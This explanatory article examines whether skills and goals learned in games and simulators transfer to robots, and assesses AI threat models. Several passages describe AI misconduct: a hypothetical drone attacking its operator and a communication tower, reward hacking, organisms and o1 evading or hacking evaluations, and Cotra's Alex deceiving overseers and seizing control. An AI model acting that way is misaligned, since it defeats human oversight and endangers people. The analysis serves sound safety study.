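# How far skills and goals learned in simulated games transfer to robots in the physical world

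## What would it mean for something learned in a game to carry over to a robot?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a control program in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. NVIDIA's *What Is Sim-to-Real?*, a teaching page for robot developers, describes the aim as a program that performs well in the real world after training mostly or entirely in simulation. Roboticists do this because trials on real machines are slow and expensive. Some accounts of AI risk stretch the idea much further by supposing that an agent trained in video games or other virtual worlds would take its skills, and perhaps its goals, into a robot, drone or aircraft and be dangerous there. How plausible that is depends on what is supposed to carry over and from which kind of virtual world.

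### A shooter agent and a humanoid

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released Pixels2Play, a program that plays shooting games. Twenty times a second, it receives an image of the screen, shrunk to 192 by 192 pixels, and returns up to four key presses, a mouse movement and up to two mouse buttons. If it holds down the W key, the character walks forward. The game's software animates the legs, so the program never has to control the character's steps.

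Now consider the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist, by the count in *SENTINEL* (2025), a paper on controlling it. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, trained a controller that gives this robot a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. A simpler loop then turns each target into motor force by a fixed rule:

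torque = K₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − K₂ × joint speed

The motor pushes harder the further a joint is from its target, and the second term acts as a brake. The controller receives joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, its own recent outputs and a description of the motion it should imitate, but no pictures.

The game-playing program cannot directly control the robot. Its network takes in pixels and outputs key presses, so it has no input for a knee angle and no output for moving a hip. Engineers would have to replace the input and output layers, and nothing in the game would have trained the remaining layers to keep a body upright.

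There is a way around this, but it can make a transfer look larger than it is. The robot in Luo and colleagues' work also accepts commands from a keyboard or gamepad. A planning program turns the commanded speed, direction and walking style into a short stretch of motion, which the controller then tracks. In principle, someone could connect the shooter agent's W key to that planner. The game agent would then choose where to go, while a controller trained for this particular body would produce every step. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer controller for the G1 that uses the same split: one system perceives the scene and selects a motion, and a fast controller without vision handles the dynamics. When a game-trained agent is reported to be "controlling a robot", how much has transferred therefore depends heavily on which of the two layers came from the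 game.

### How such programs learn

Both programs are policies. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. A policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights.

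One way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The policy acts, the training program computes a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely. This takes an enormous number of trials. The robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) needed about one hundred years of experience, which a cluster of computers produced in 50 hours. Gathering experience that quickly is only possible in a simulator, a program that computes how a body and its surroundings respond to each action.

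In competitive games, an agent can also train by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Berner and colleagues used self-play to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so its opponents improved as it did.

The other main way is learning from demonstrations, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. In the standard definition, given by Pearce and Zhu (2021) in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, researchers collect pairs of an observation and the action a human took in response, then choose the weights that minimise the total mismatch between the policy's actions and the human's. The procedure uses no reward. Yue and colleagues trained Pixels2Play this way on more than 8,300 hours of human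 play. *AceAction-5M* (2026) assembles about 5,180 hours, of which about 2,100 are Counter-Strike.

Cloning is popular for commercial games because reinforcement learning takes more work to set up for each game. *Pixels to Play* (2025) points out that developers must instrument the game to extract a reward such as the score, which usually ties the agent to a single title. But Pearce and Zhu note that a cloned policy can do no better than its demonstrator, and that small errors lead it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes further errors. Yue and colleagues had people take over whenever the agent got stuck, and added those corrections to the training data to reduce this drift. They also describe a subtler failure called causal confusion, in which a driving policy may learn to brake when the brake light is on, since the two always occur together in the recordings.

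Developers often train a model on a large, rough dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, good one. Pearce and Zhu first used 95 hours of play recorded from public servers, then about three hours of clean expert play.

### What changes between a game and a robot

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of writing down a task, the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

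- the states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- the actions available;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone;
- a reward function;
- a discount, γ, usually a little below 1.

Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent seldom observes the full state. It receives partial information, such as the visible part of a map or a set of sensor readings, so many policies include some form of memory.

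*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, an OpenAI robot hand that turns a block in its palm until the block reaches a requested orientation.

| Part | Dota 2 agent | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | About 16,000 values describing the visible game | 22 numbers: fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still needed |
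| Actions | One of 8,000 to 80,000 options, 7.5 times a second | A change of angle for the joints, in 11 possible sizes, about 12 times a second |
| Transition rule | The game's code | A physics simulator in training, then the physical world |
| Reward | Signals such as characters dying and resources collected, minus the other team's reward | Reduction in the angle to the target, plus 5 for reaching it, minus 20 for a drop |

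Every row differs between the Dota agent and the hand. (The discount is a setting of the training algorithm and need not differ.) The step from the simulated hand to the physical one was much smaller. The designers deliberately kept the same observations and actions, leaving out sensors they could not simulate well, and the main thing that changed was the transition rule. That change is still hard to handle because simulated friction, motors and sensors never quite match real ones, a mismatch known as the reality gap. But moving from Dota to a hand is a far broader problem, so success in moving from a simulated hand to a physical one is only weak evidence about whether skills learned in Dota would carry over to a hand.

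### Four things that might carry over

The training method is the easiest to move. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the hand with the same distributed training program that produced the Dota agent OpenAI Five, "without any modifications". OpenAI explained that the algorithm and training code were the same, but the network design, environment and training settings were different. The hand learned from scratch, without any weights from the Dota agent, so nothing specific to Dota could have carried over. Methods also move from robots to games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design of its game-playing model from GR00T N1, a model built for robots.

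Trained weights can carry over when the inputs and outputs still fit. NitroGen learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, with the actions all translated into one gamepad layout. Magne and colleagues then fine-tuned it on a held-out game and compared it with an identical network trained from random weights with the same data and computing budget. The pretrained weights gave an average relative improvement of 10% in one set of tests, and up to 52% on some kinds of task when only 30 hours of data were available. Weights do not always fit even within one game, because updates to Dota 2 and to the agent's inputs could change the size of the network's layers and the meaning of its observations. To avoid starting again, Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty operations on the weights over ten months, which they called "surgery".

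A skill carries over when the behaviour still succeeds in the new setting. Luo and colleagues had their controller imitate the same 124 motions in simulation and on the physical G1 robot. It completed all of them in simulation and 123 on the robot, with the largest loss of accuracy at the feet. But a policy's weights can be copied to a robot without the skill carrying over. OpenAI trained one robot-hand policy without varying the simulator's physics and appearance, and its median number of successful rotations on the real hand was zero.

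The fourth candidate is a goal, which can mean two different things. Dactyl's policy receives a target orientation as an input, and on the physical hand it still turned the block towards whatever orientation the operators requested. Its goal carried over in a weak sense, and the operators could replace it at any moment. The accounts of risk rely on a stronger sense, in which a goal is a tendency to bring about a certain outcome that persists when nobody asks for it and finds new means when the old ones fail. If the shooter agent were connected to a wheeled robot with a camera, and the robot turned to keep people in the centre of its view, that could be an aiming habit left over from the game. The evidence for a goal would be considerably stronger if someone closed a door between the robot and the people, and the robot found another way round by a route unlike anything in its training.

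### Three kinds of virtual world

Simulated worlds also differ in what they were built for. Commercial video games are made for people to play, so their physics has to be convincing and fast, and they rarely let outside programs control them. To test their agent inside such games, Magne and colleagues had to intercept the system clock to advance each game frame by frame. Many games are also too slow for large-scale trial and error. Pearce and Zhu report that the 1990s shooter Doom can run at 7,000 frames a second on one ordinary processor, while Counter-Strike: Global Offensive runs at about 200 on a modern graphics card.

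Physics simulators built for robotics, such as MuJoCo and Isaac Lab, compute the forces at each joint and point of contact, which games mostly leave out. They are still approximations. The MuJoCo model of OpenAI's robot hand treated the fingertips as rigid and applied force directly at the joints, whereas the real hand has soft rubber fingertips and pulls on tendons.

Generated worlds are the newest kind. A neural network called a world model, trained largely on video, predicts what the agent would see next after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is an example. Any regularities in the world come from the network's training data rather than from programmed physics, so a scene can look right even though an object in it has no consistent weight.

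Training a robot with a game engine is different from training it in a game. *A Call for Deeper Collaboration between Robotics and Game Development*, by Leite, Ahlberg and colleagues, reports that Unity, a widely used tool for making games, has become common in robotics too, and that game engines often trade fidelity for speed. OpenAI drew the images for training Dactyl's vision network with Unity and computed the physics with MuJoCo, but Dactyl never played a game. Both Dactyl and the G1 controller learned to move in robotics simulators, so neither is an example of a skill learned in a game transferring to a robot.

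### What becomes of the reward

Reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights. It normally plays no part after training ends, so the robot does not compute it. Dactyl's policy never received the reward as an input, even in training. A second network, the value network, learned to predict future reward from simulator data that the physical hand could not supply, and the developers used it only during training. Engineers may, however, let learning continue after deployment or include a score among the policy's observations. A policy that takes a game's screen as input could observe a score displayed there, although Pearce and Zhu cropped theirs out.

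Some shooter agents are trained without any reward. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained a policy on about 475 hours of recorded human play of the 1996 shooter Quake. Ten times a second, it sets 33 keys, three mouse buttons and the mouse movement. The evaluation software read kills and health from the game, but the policy never received either. The agent killed at least one enemy in 19 of 20 two-minute runs and never completed the level, and a second batch of 20 runs gave the same two counts. The policy reproduces what people did when the screen looked similar, so the agent could easily seem to be pursuing kills even though no step of its training rewarded them. Pearce and Zhu's agent is an intermediate case because its network also learned to estimate a score, with 1 point for a kill and deductions for deaths and shots fired. That side task may have influenced the weights, but the estimate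 was never used to select actions.

A policy trained on reward may still have a lasting aim after the reward is removed, because the weights that the reward shaped remain. Reinforcement learning on points might produce a network that represents some outcome closely tied to points and picks actions that lead to it. It might equally produce a large set of responses that earned points in the training environments. The two can score identically throughout training and behave differently only where the old responses no longer lead to the old outcome. The claim that a particular policy will go on seeking points is therefore a hypothesis about what it learned, which can't be determined from the reward function alone. Testing it requires putting the policy in a setting where the two would behave differently.

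## Which threat models assume that game-trained agents become dangerous in a body?

People who warn about game-trained agents seldom say whether they expect a skill, a goal or only a training method to carry over to the physical world. Sorted by that question, their warnings make five claims, two of which place the agent directly in a robot or weapon. In one, an agent that earned reward for kills would go on killing. In the other, a drone that earned points for destroying targets would attack whoever withheld permission to strike. A third, broader claim, which doesn't assume a body, is that AI systems trained on many simulated tasks may acquire large-scale goals. The last two claims concern human decisions. Armed forces might build game methods into weapons, and developers might trust an agent because it behaved well in a simulator.

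### Aggression carries over

In 2016 Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, announced an agent that played the shooting game Doom. They reported that it outperformed both the game's built-in opponents and human players in deathmatches, where players score by killing one another. The online magazine Salon covered it as a breach of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, the fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Salon's writer accepted that the agent could so far kill people only on the game's version of Mars, but worried that someone could easily port it elsewhere because its designers had made it navigate the world as humans do. The writer also feared that, because training had rewarded the agent for killing more people, in the real world "it wouldn't be satisfied with a single kill" and its appetite for death would only grow.

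For this to happen, the agent's ability to find and shoot opponents would have to work through a robot's camera and motors. The agent would also need to have learned something like a desire for kills, rather than a large set of responses to Doom's screen, and that desire would have to extend to real people. An appetite that grows with each kill requires a further assumption. Rewarding every kill favours a policy that keeps killing until the match ends, but if each kill earns the same reward, nothing in the reward makes the tenth more attractive than the first. Lample and Chaplot also designed the agent so that they could train separate models for different phases of the game, so it is unclear which part of the agent would contain a single appetite.

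The same worry came back with the Counter-Strike agent that Pearce and Zhu built in 2021. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Chinese AI optimized for killing*, drew attention to the score in their paper:

r = 1.0K − 0.5D − 0.02F

In the formula, K stands for a kill, D for the agent's own death and F for a shot fired. The post describes the formula as a dark version of Asimov's laws, in which the agent must kill, must protect itself unless that conflicts with killing, and must save ammunition unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

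But the terms in the formula trade off against each other instead of being ranked that way. Two deaths or fifty shots cancel one kill, so an agent that fired more than fifty shots per kill would lose points by fighting. The formula also didn't determine the agent's actions, which came from copying human players.

The post's author concluded from the paper that anyone with modest computing power and public data could build autonomous weapons. The agent killed about 30 opponents an hour in the game, and the author thought that slightly more intelligent, mass-produced "slaughterbots" might decimate entire cities within hours. The author also stressed that the researchers worked at Tsinghua University, which the post describes as heavily involved in research for the Chinese military.

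One commenter replied that research on a military-looking game would be no easier to transfer to robots than research on a game without weapons, and that either would take an enormous engineering effort. The agent had learned by copying human play on maps that never change, where each command produces a predictable movement, and a military robot has neither advantage. Another commenter called the post alarmist, because universities and companies had been entering similar agents in Doom competitions for years.

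The post's author replied that Counter-Strike has much more realistic graphics, physics and tactics than Doom, let alone Super Mario. In one of Pearce and Zhu's tests, the agent stayed in one place and shot at moving targets that looked like people. The post's author imagined connecting that agent to a physical gun turret through "suitable middleware". A turret is a much better candidate for transfer than a walking robot, because it has no legs to control and its movements resemble those of a computer mouse. The author and the critic disagree about where the difficulty lies, with the author looking mainly at what the agent sees and the critic at what its commands do.

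But the turret example also shifts the claim away from the agent's goals. Somebody has to build the turret, load it and point it at people, and by then it doesn't matter whether the agent has killing as a goal. A phrase like "optimized for killing" makes this shift easy to miss because it can describe either how researchers judged an agent or the agent's own goal.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes an agent's design objective, which is what its makers selected it to do well, from its own goals, which are what it wants to achieve. Insects sustain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what the society is for. Ngo thinks OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, are probably similar, though he worries about the goals of future AI systems.

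### Points above orders

The Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of its May 2023 London conference on future combat aircraft included a story from Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The War Zone reproduced the original wording in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. In Hamilton's account, "one simulated test" gave a drone the task of finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator having the final say on each strike. Because training had reinforced destroying the sites, the drone came to treat the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator.

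In Hamilton's story, the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing its operator, so it instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The simulation never took place. On 2 June, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run one and called the story a hypothetical thought experiment, Air Force Times reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). The Royal Aeronautical Society updated its summary the same day. Hamilton now said that he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. He added that "we've never run that experiment" and would not need to in order to realise that the outcome was plausible.

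Full Fact found no details of the thought experiment or of where outside the military it had originated (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Tuquero (2023), in a fact-check for PolitiFact, rated the claim false. Reuters reported that people kept sharing it (*Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical*, 2023).

With the event gone, an argument remains, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose the drone earns 1 point for each site it destroys, there are N sites, and the operator forbids a fraction v of the strikes. An obedient drone earns (1 − v)N points. A drone that first disables the operator pays a penalty c and can then strike every site, which earns it N − c. Disabling the operator therefore pays whenever

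vN > c

With ten sites and three refusals, any penalty below 3 points is too small to prevent the attack. The trainers can raise the penalty for killing the operator as high as they like, but if they forget to add one for the tower, then by the same inequality a single refusal is enough to make the tower worth destroying.

The inequality also shows what the story assumes. The drone has to earn points even for strikes the operator has forbidden, or it would gain nothing by silencing the operator. Silence also has to count as permission, because a drone whose weapon stayed locked until it received a positive order could never score again after killing its operator. And the simulator's programmers have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone can attack. Even then, the drone would have to hit the tower by chance during training or work out the benefit in advance, because reinforcement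 learning can only strengthen actions the agent has tried.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for the general pattern, in which a policy earns reward in a way its trainers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts a case in which researchers trained a policy to grab a ball with a claw, using human judgments as the reward. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the judges rewarded it. The case makes Hamilton's mechanism realistic, but it supports only the general pattern, because misleading human judges is quite different from attacking an overseer.

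The drone in the story also never leaves the simulator. For it to endanger a real operator, someone would have to install the policy in an armed aircraft, and the policy would have to respond to a real control station as it had to the simulated one. A learned habit might be enough if the two stations looked alike to its sensors. If they looked different, the policy would need something closer to a goal, and enough understanding to recognise what was now blocking that goal.

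Military practice is another obstacle. In early 2022 Deborah Lee James, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told Defense News that she doubted the service would let an autonomous system switch targets if people would die as a result. This was a prediction about policy. At the time, the Air Force was planning experiments in which software would fly six F-16 fighters, with human pilots handling the take-off.

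### Broad goals generalise

The arguments that AI safety researchers take most seriously concern systems much more capable than an agent that plays shooter games. Ngo asks how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks, might come to seek power over people. He begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any final goal. An agent would pursue those means dangerously only if its final goals were large enough to benefit from them and it followed those goals even to extreme outcomes. Ngo asks what kind of training could produce such an agent.

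His answer relies heavily on simulated worlds. He breaks goal-directedness down into six abilities:

- awareness of being part of the world;
- planning;
- choosing plans by their outcomes;
- sensitivity to distant and long-term effects;
- internal unity;
- flexibility when circumstances change.

Ngo does not expect these to appear automatically in any intelligent system. Training has to select for them, and his central example is "a reinforcement learning agent in a complex simulated 3D environment". Agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions generally do better in such a world, so training favors them. This pressure may be stronger in a "complex competitive multi-agent environment", such as self-play in a game, because an agent facing opponents has to keep revising its plans. Ngo adds that the effect of many agents interacting is very hard to predict, since in humans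 it also produced altruism.

Next, the agent leaves the simulation. No training task will be as large or as long as running a company, so training will not directly select for goals on that scale. Ngo expects agents to develop such goals anyway. He points to humans, whose ancestors evolved in small groups, yet some of whom now try to influence the whole world over centuries. He suggests that an agent's goals are defined in terms of its concepts, and broaden as those concepts do. In one of his examples, an agent that learned in a simulation to value or avoid something comes to value or avoid the real version too. An agent might also learn a more general goal from training, so that one always rewarded for gathering resources ends up wanting as many as possible.

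Ngo illustrates the transfer by asking the reader to imagine being pulled out of a simulation into a real world much like it. The reader would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships. The comparison depends on the two worlds being similar and on the reader already having rich concepts of food and friendship. Whether a game-trained agent's attitudes could transfer likewise depends on what it learned to represent. If its only concept of a resource is a number in the corner of a screen, it might find no counterpart outside the game.

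In the discussion beneath the essay, Ngo is less certain than the argument might suggest, saying he is "pretty uncertain" which kind of goal training will produce by default. An AI rewarded for solving maths problems, with no opportunity to seize resources during training, may learn the goal of solving them by any means possible, or only the goal of solving them by thinking. He gives the example of fetching a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would slightly raise the chance that one arrives, but most people never consider it, because they are simply getting a coffee and not maximising the probability of having one. A commenter objected that humans launched rockets without ever being trained to, so the absence of a strategy from training does not rule it out later.

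*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) discusses game playing more explicitly. It describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex receives an image of a computer screen and returns keystrokes, nearly the same interface as the shooter agent Pixels2Play. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text and video, then trains it to imitate people using computers, and finally uses reinforcement learning on many different tasks.

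Some of those tasks are games, including chess, StarCraft, Go and poker. Alex may receive reward for "its score in the game, its probability of winning", or how sensible its play looks to experts. In some games it can cheat without its opponent noticing, and the trainers may give much less reward for winning by cheating than for losing honestly. Elsewhere Cotra lists "a game engine" as a possible source of reward, along with human judgments and the outputs of other models. Games are only one kind of task on her list, which also includes maths, programming, answering questions and business advice.

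Cotra argues that such varied and difficult training would give Alex a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans. Alex would also understand its own position, including how the people at Magma decide on its rewards. While they controlled it, the best way to earn reward would be to look safe at all times and to deceive them when that would earn more reward. Later, Magma deploys many copies of Alex to speed up research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. Seizing control would then help Alex achieve almost any aim it might have, whether reward itself or something else.

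The scenario assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training keeps working as they scale it up, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the scaling assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to show what would happen without special effort, and says she does not necessarily believe them. When she wrote, she also expected AI to develop more slowly and with more division of labour than in the scenario.

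Alex acts through the internet and would reach physical equipment through the people and companies that use its research, which includes robotics and manufacturing. Little of the scenario therefore involves moving a game skill into a machine. Cotra also doesn't treat existing game agents as early versions of Alex. She writes that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences, and she credits language models with more flexible understanding because they learned from more varied material. Her account implies that an agent trained on one shooter game should have few broad goals to transfer to other settings.

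Ngo and colleagues moved the argument still further from simulated worlds by assuming a large model that learns from existing data and then from human feedback on computer-based tasks. They also defined a goal more exactly, saying that a policy has one if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition allows for goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new setting but uses that competence to pursue something its trainers did not intend.

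In the separately published *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra describes one kind of evidence that could count against all this. Researchers would first show that a model can recognise, say, the colour red. They would then propose a training procedure that rewards it for approaching red objects, and predict that it will learn to approach purple ones instead. If they could make such predictions correctly and repeatedly in many domains, she would become considerably less worried, because this would show that people can foresee when training fails to produce a reward-maximising policy. She gives much less weight to other experiments on the models of 2022, because learning about future AI from them seemed to her somewhat like aliens trying to judge the danger of a human landing by experimenting on mice. A sceptic could fairly answer that this makes her claim untestable by most experiments that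 anyone can run.

### Deliberate use

The danger might also come from people who turn a method developed for games into a weapon. In 2018 the BBC reported such a warning from the British armed forces under the headline *UK military fears robots learning war from video games*. The report was based on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a paper on how the armed forces should combine people with robots and AI up to 2035.

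The headline is misleading about the robots, because the scenario in the passage that the BBC quotes involves a program moving from one virtual setting to another, with no physical body. The ministry observes that developers were training advanced AI in tactical reasoning on computer strategy games, and gives DeepMind's work on StarCraft II as an example. It says such AIs "could then be readily adapted" to choose tactics in advanced persistent threats, which are long-running cyber-attacks that steal information or disable infrastructure. Copying software costs almost nothing, so an attacker with little expertise could buy or steal such a system. The ministry expected this to be a problem by 2020 or soon after.

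Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, disputed the word "readily". He told the BBC that current systems were specific to one task and that adapting them to a new area took considerable skill and expertise. He said bots that could carry out sophisticated attacks on their own were "fairly far away". Murdoch was describing the AI of 2018, when human players had recently beaten the StarCraft bots in a tournament. A year later, AI reached human-level play in StarCraft II. But his point about adaptation does not depend on how well a program plays, because a stronger program may be just as specialised.

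British defence researchers did go on to work with StarCraft II. Cambridge Consultants, a contractor, describes a project that used the game as a proxy for the real world, to help analysts find what matters in large amounts of data from satellites, drones and radio. A government account of a related workshop, *Learning from artificial intelligence with gaming*, reports that the wider project applied AI to command and control and demonstrated its methods through commercial games. In the LessWrong discussion, the Counter-Strike post's author pointed to a NATO report on using AlphaStar's techniques to support military decision-makers. These sources confirm that armed forces look to games for methods, but the uses they describe are advice and analysis for human commanders, and none puts a game-trained policy in charge of a weapon.

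The UK Ministry of Defence paper also gives reasons why a military might eventually want more automated vehicles. A remotely operated vehicle needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The more a vehicle can do automatically, the less it depends on that link. But automation added for this reason may also reduce operators' control, because it gives them fewer opportunities to intervene. The ministry also expected phones, quadcopters and self-driving vehicles to make image recognition and automated navigation cheap enough for minor groups to use. At the time, it said Britain did not operate lethal autonomous systems and had no plans to develop them.

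The threat model of deliberate use requires less transfer from the game than the others do. A weapons developer can take a published training algorithm, discard the game agent's weights, and train a new policy in a military simulator, much as OpenAI reused its Dota training program for a robot hand. The policy needs no lasting goal of its own, because its users choose the target. The main obstacle is getting the new policy to work on hardware, an engineering problem that a determined group can spend money and time on.

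### False assurance

An agent may pass every test in a simulator and then behave differently outside it. In the simplest version of this threat, the conditions change and the policy responds in a way that no tester had seen. This can be dangerous even if the agent deceives nobody and has no hidden aim. For example, a heavy robot can injure a bystander by losing its balance.

Repeated testing can limit the estimated risk only for the conditions the tester sampled. If an agent completes N independent runs without causing harm, the tester can be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than about 3/N of such runs, or about one in a thousand after 3,000 harmless runs. But if a real floor is slippery in a way that the simulator never reproduces, a million more simulated runs will not show how the agent behaves on it.

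In the more alarming version, the policy behaves well because it recognises that it is in a simulator. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a capable policy could detect whether it is being trained in the real world, on recorded data or "in a simulated environment", and use this to judge which misbehaviour people would penalise. Flaws in the simulated images and contact forces might give it many clues. Anyone who tested an agent in a sealed simulated world before releasing it would face the same problem.

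Ngo and colleagues take their precedent from a 2001 study by Wilke and colleagues of digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to recognise when the researchers were evaluating them, and they stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. The case is useful because such simple programs can hardly have planned this. If testers remove every program that shows a behaviour during the test, the survivors will include any that show it only at other times. In 2025 Ngo and colleagues added a more recent example, in which OpenAI's language model o1 hacked the virtual environment it was being tested in to reach hidden information it needed for a task.

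Cotra's scenario has the same structure on a larger scale. In the laboratory Alex earns reward by winning games, proving theorems and appearing trustworthy. After deployment it could also earn reward by altering records, coercing people or taking over the computers that store its reward. Its motives need not change between the two settings, because what changes is the range of things it can get away with. Magma's tests therefore come back clean whether Alex is safe or merely biding its time. In terms of probability, a test result should shift a tester's opinion only to the extent that

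P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | pretending)

differs from 1. If Alex can recognise the tests and pass them all, both probabilities are close to 1, and the tester has learned almost nothing about which of the two models it is.

Some researchers reply that developers can vary training and testing much more, so that a policy cannot tell one kind of situation from another or rely on one evaluator's weaknesses. Others would deliberately offer Alex chances to misbehave and penalise it for taking them. In her *Appendices*, Cotra agrees that both measures would help somewhat, since an Alex that suspects a trap would probably pass up some chances to cheat, including some where it would have succeeded. But she expects it to look for cues that distinguish a trap from an ordinary task, and she worries that very varied training would force it to plan more where it might otherwise have followed simple rules.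 Penalising a failed attempt to seize control could also teach it to wait for a better moment. Her answers all assume a model that understands people and its own training very well, whereas the simple version of the claim, with the slippery floor, applies to any policy.

### Which premises each claim needs

Five premises cover most of what these claims require. The first is that a skill still works in the new setting. The second is that the policy has a goal in the strong sense, meaning an aim that persists when nobody asks for it. The third is that, outside the simulator, the policy seeks the real counterpart of the outcome it pursued in the simulator. The fourth is that the machine can injure people with what it carries or can reach. The fifth is that nobody intervenes in time, which may be because people lack the means or because those in control want the harm.

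| Claim | Skill transfers | Goal exists | Goal transfers | Body suffices for harm | People cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression carries over | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Points above orders | Needed | Not needed if a trained habit is enough | Needed only if real obstacles look unlike simulated ones | Needed | Needed; the agent itself removes the control |
| Broad goals generalise | Needed for planning, not for movement | Needed | Needed | Not needed; the agent can act through computers and people | Needed |
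| Deliberate use | Not needed if developers train a new policy with the same method | Not needed; the user picks the target | Not needed | Needed for weapons, not for cyber-attacks | Needed of the defenders; the user does not want to stop it |
| False assurance | Not needed if a malfunction does the harm | Needed only if the agent hides its behaviour to serve an aim | Needed only in that same case | Needed for physical harm | Needed until someone notices |

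## Why do policies trained in simulation fail on hardware, and how is the gap closed?

A policy that works in a simulator may fail on the robot, even when engineers built the simulator for that particular robot. An agent trained in a commercial game would face the same obstacles and more, so it would be less likely to work on a robot than a policy trained in a purpose-built simulator.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, meaning the differences between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, meaning the difference in how well one policy does in each. Engineers cannot remove the reality gap entirely, but they don't need to, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still work. Some remedies therefore improve the simulator, and others train the policy to cope with the simulator's remaining errors.

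### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and use simplified rules for friction, but real materials deform under pressure and their friction changes with speed. A grasp that holds in simulation may therefore slip on hardware. Simulated contact can also be too soft. MuJoCo, the simulator behind OpenAI's robot hand, lets touching objects overlap slightly to make the calculation smoother. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that this softness can let a simulated part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

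Many simulators also assume that a motor delivers the requested force instantly. A real motor lags behind the command, its gears have some play, and the manufacturer's software may filter the command in ways that outsiders can't inspect. The battery's voltage also drops under load and with age, which reduces the maximum force the joints can produce. A robot that jumps a ditch in simulation might fall short on a weak battery.

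Sensor readings also contain errors, which simulators often imitate by adding random noise of a fixed size. But real errors depend on distance, temperature and the surface in view, and can persist from one reading to the next. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in an image, have trouble with shiny surfaces. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on simulating such cameras, describes errors that range from small fluctuations to complete loss of signal, so a metal pan might appear to the robot as a hole.

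Colour images are usually even harder to reproduce in simulation. Glare, lens distortion and blur from camera movement all change the picture, so a policy that learned to find a cup by its clean simulated outline may miss a real one beside a bright window. Many roboticists use depth images instead, despite the holes in them, because they tend to differ less between simulation and reality.

Finally, the robot may meet situations that never occurred in simulation. Simulated people usually follow simple movement patterns, but a real person may lean across the table and take the object the robot was reaching for. Safety equipment can also create an unfamiliar situation by stopping the arm at an invisible boundary that the simulator lacked.

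Training can make these errors worse than their size suggests. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including movements that work only because of a fault in the simulated physics. For instance, if the simulator pushes overlapping objects apart too hard, a policy may learn to use the extra force. A policy can therefore rely on the few places where a simulator is wrong, even if the simulator is accurate on average. The Shanghai team recommend replaying successful runs with smaller time steps or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

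### What theory can guarantee

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard limit on the damage that a wrong simulator can do, known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain it and then improve on it. Suppose the same policy runs in the simulator and in reality, and both give the same rewards, always between 0 and R. The policy's value in each is its expected discounted reward. Let ε be the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, measured by total variation, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes. Then

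|value in simulation − value in reality| ≤ γεR ÷ (1 − γ)²

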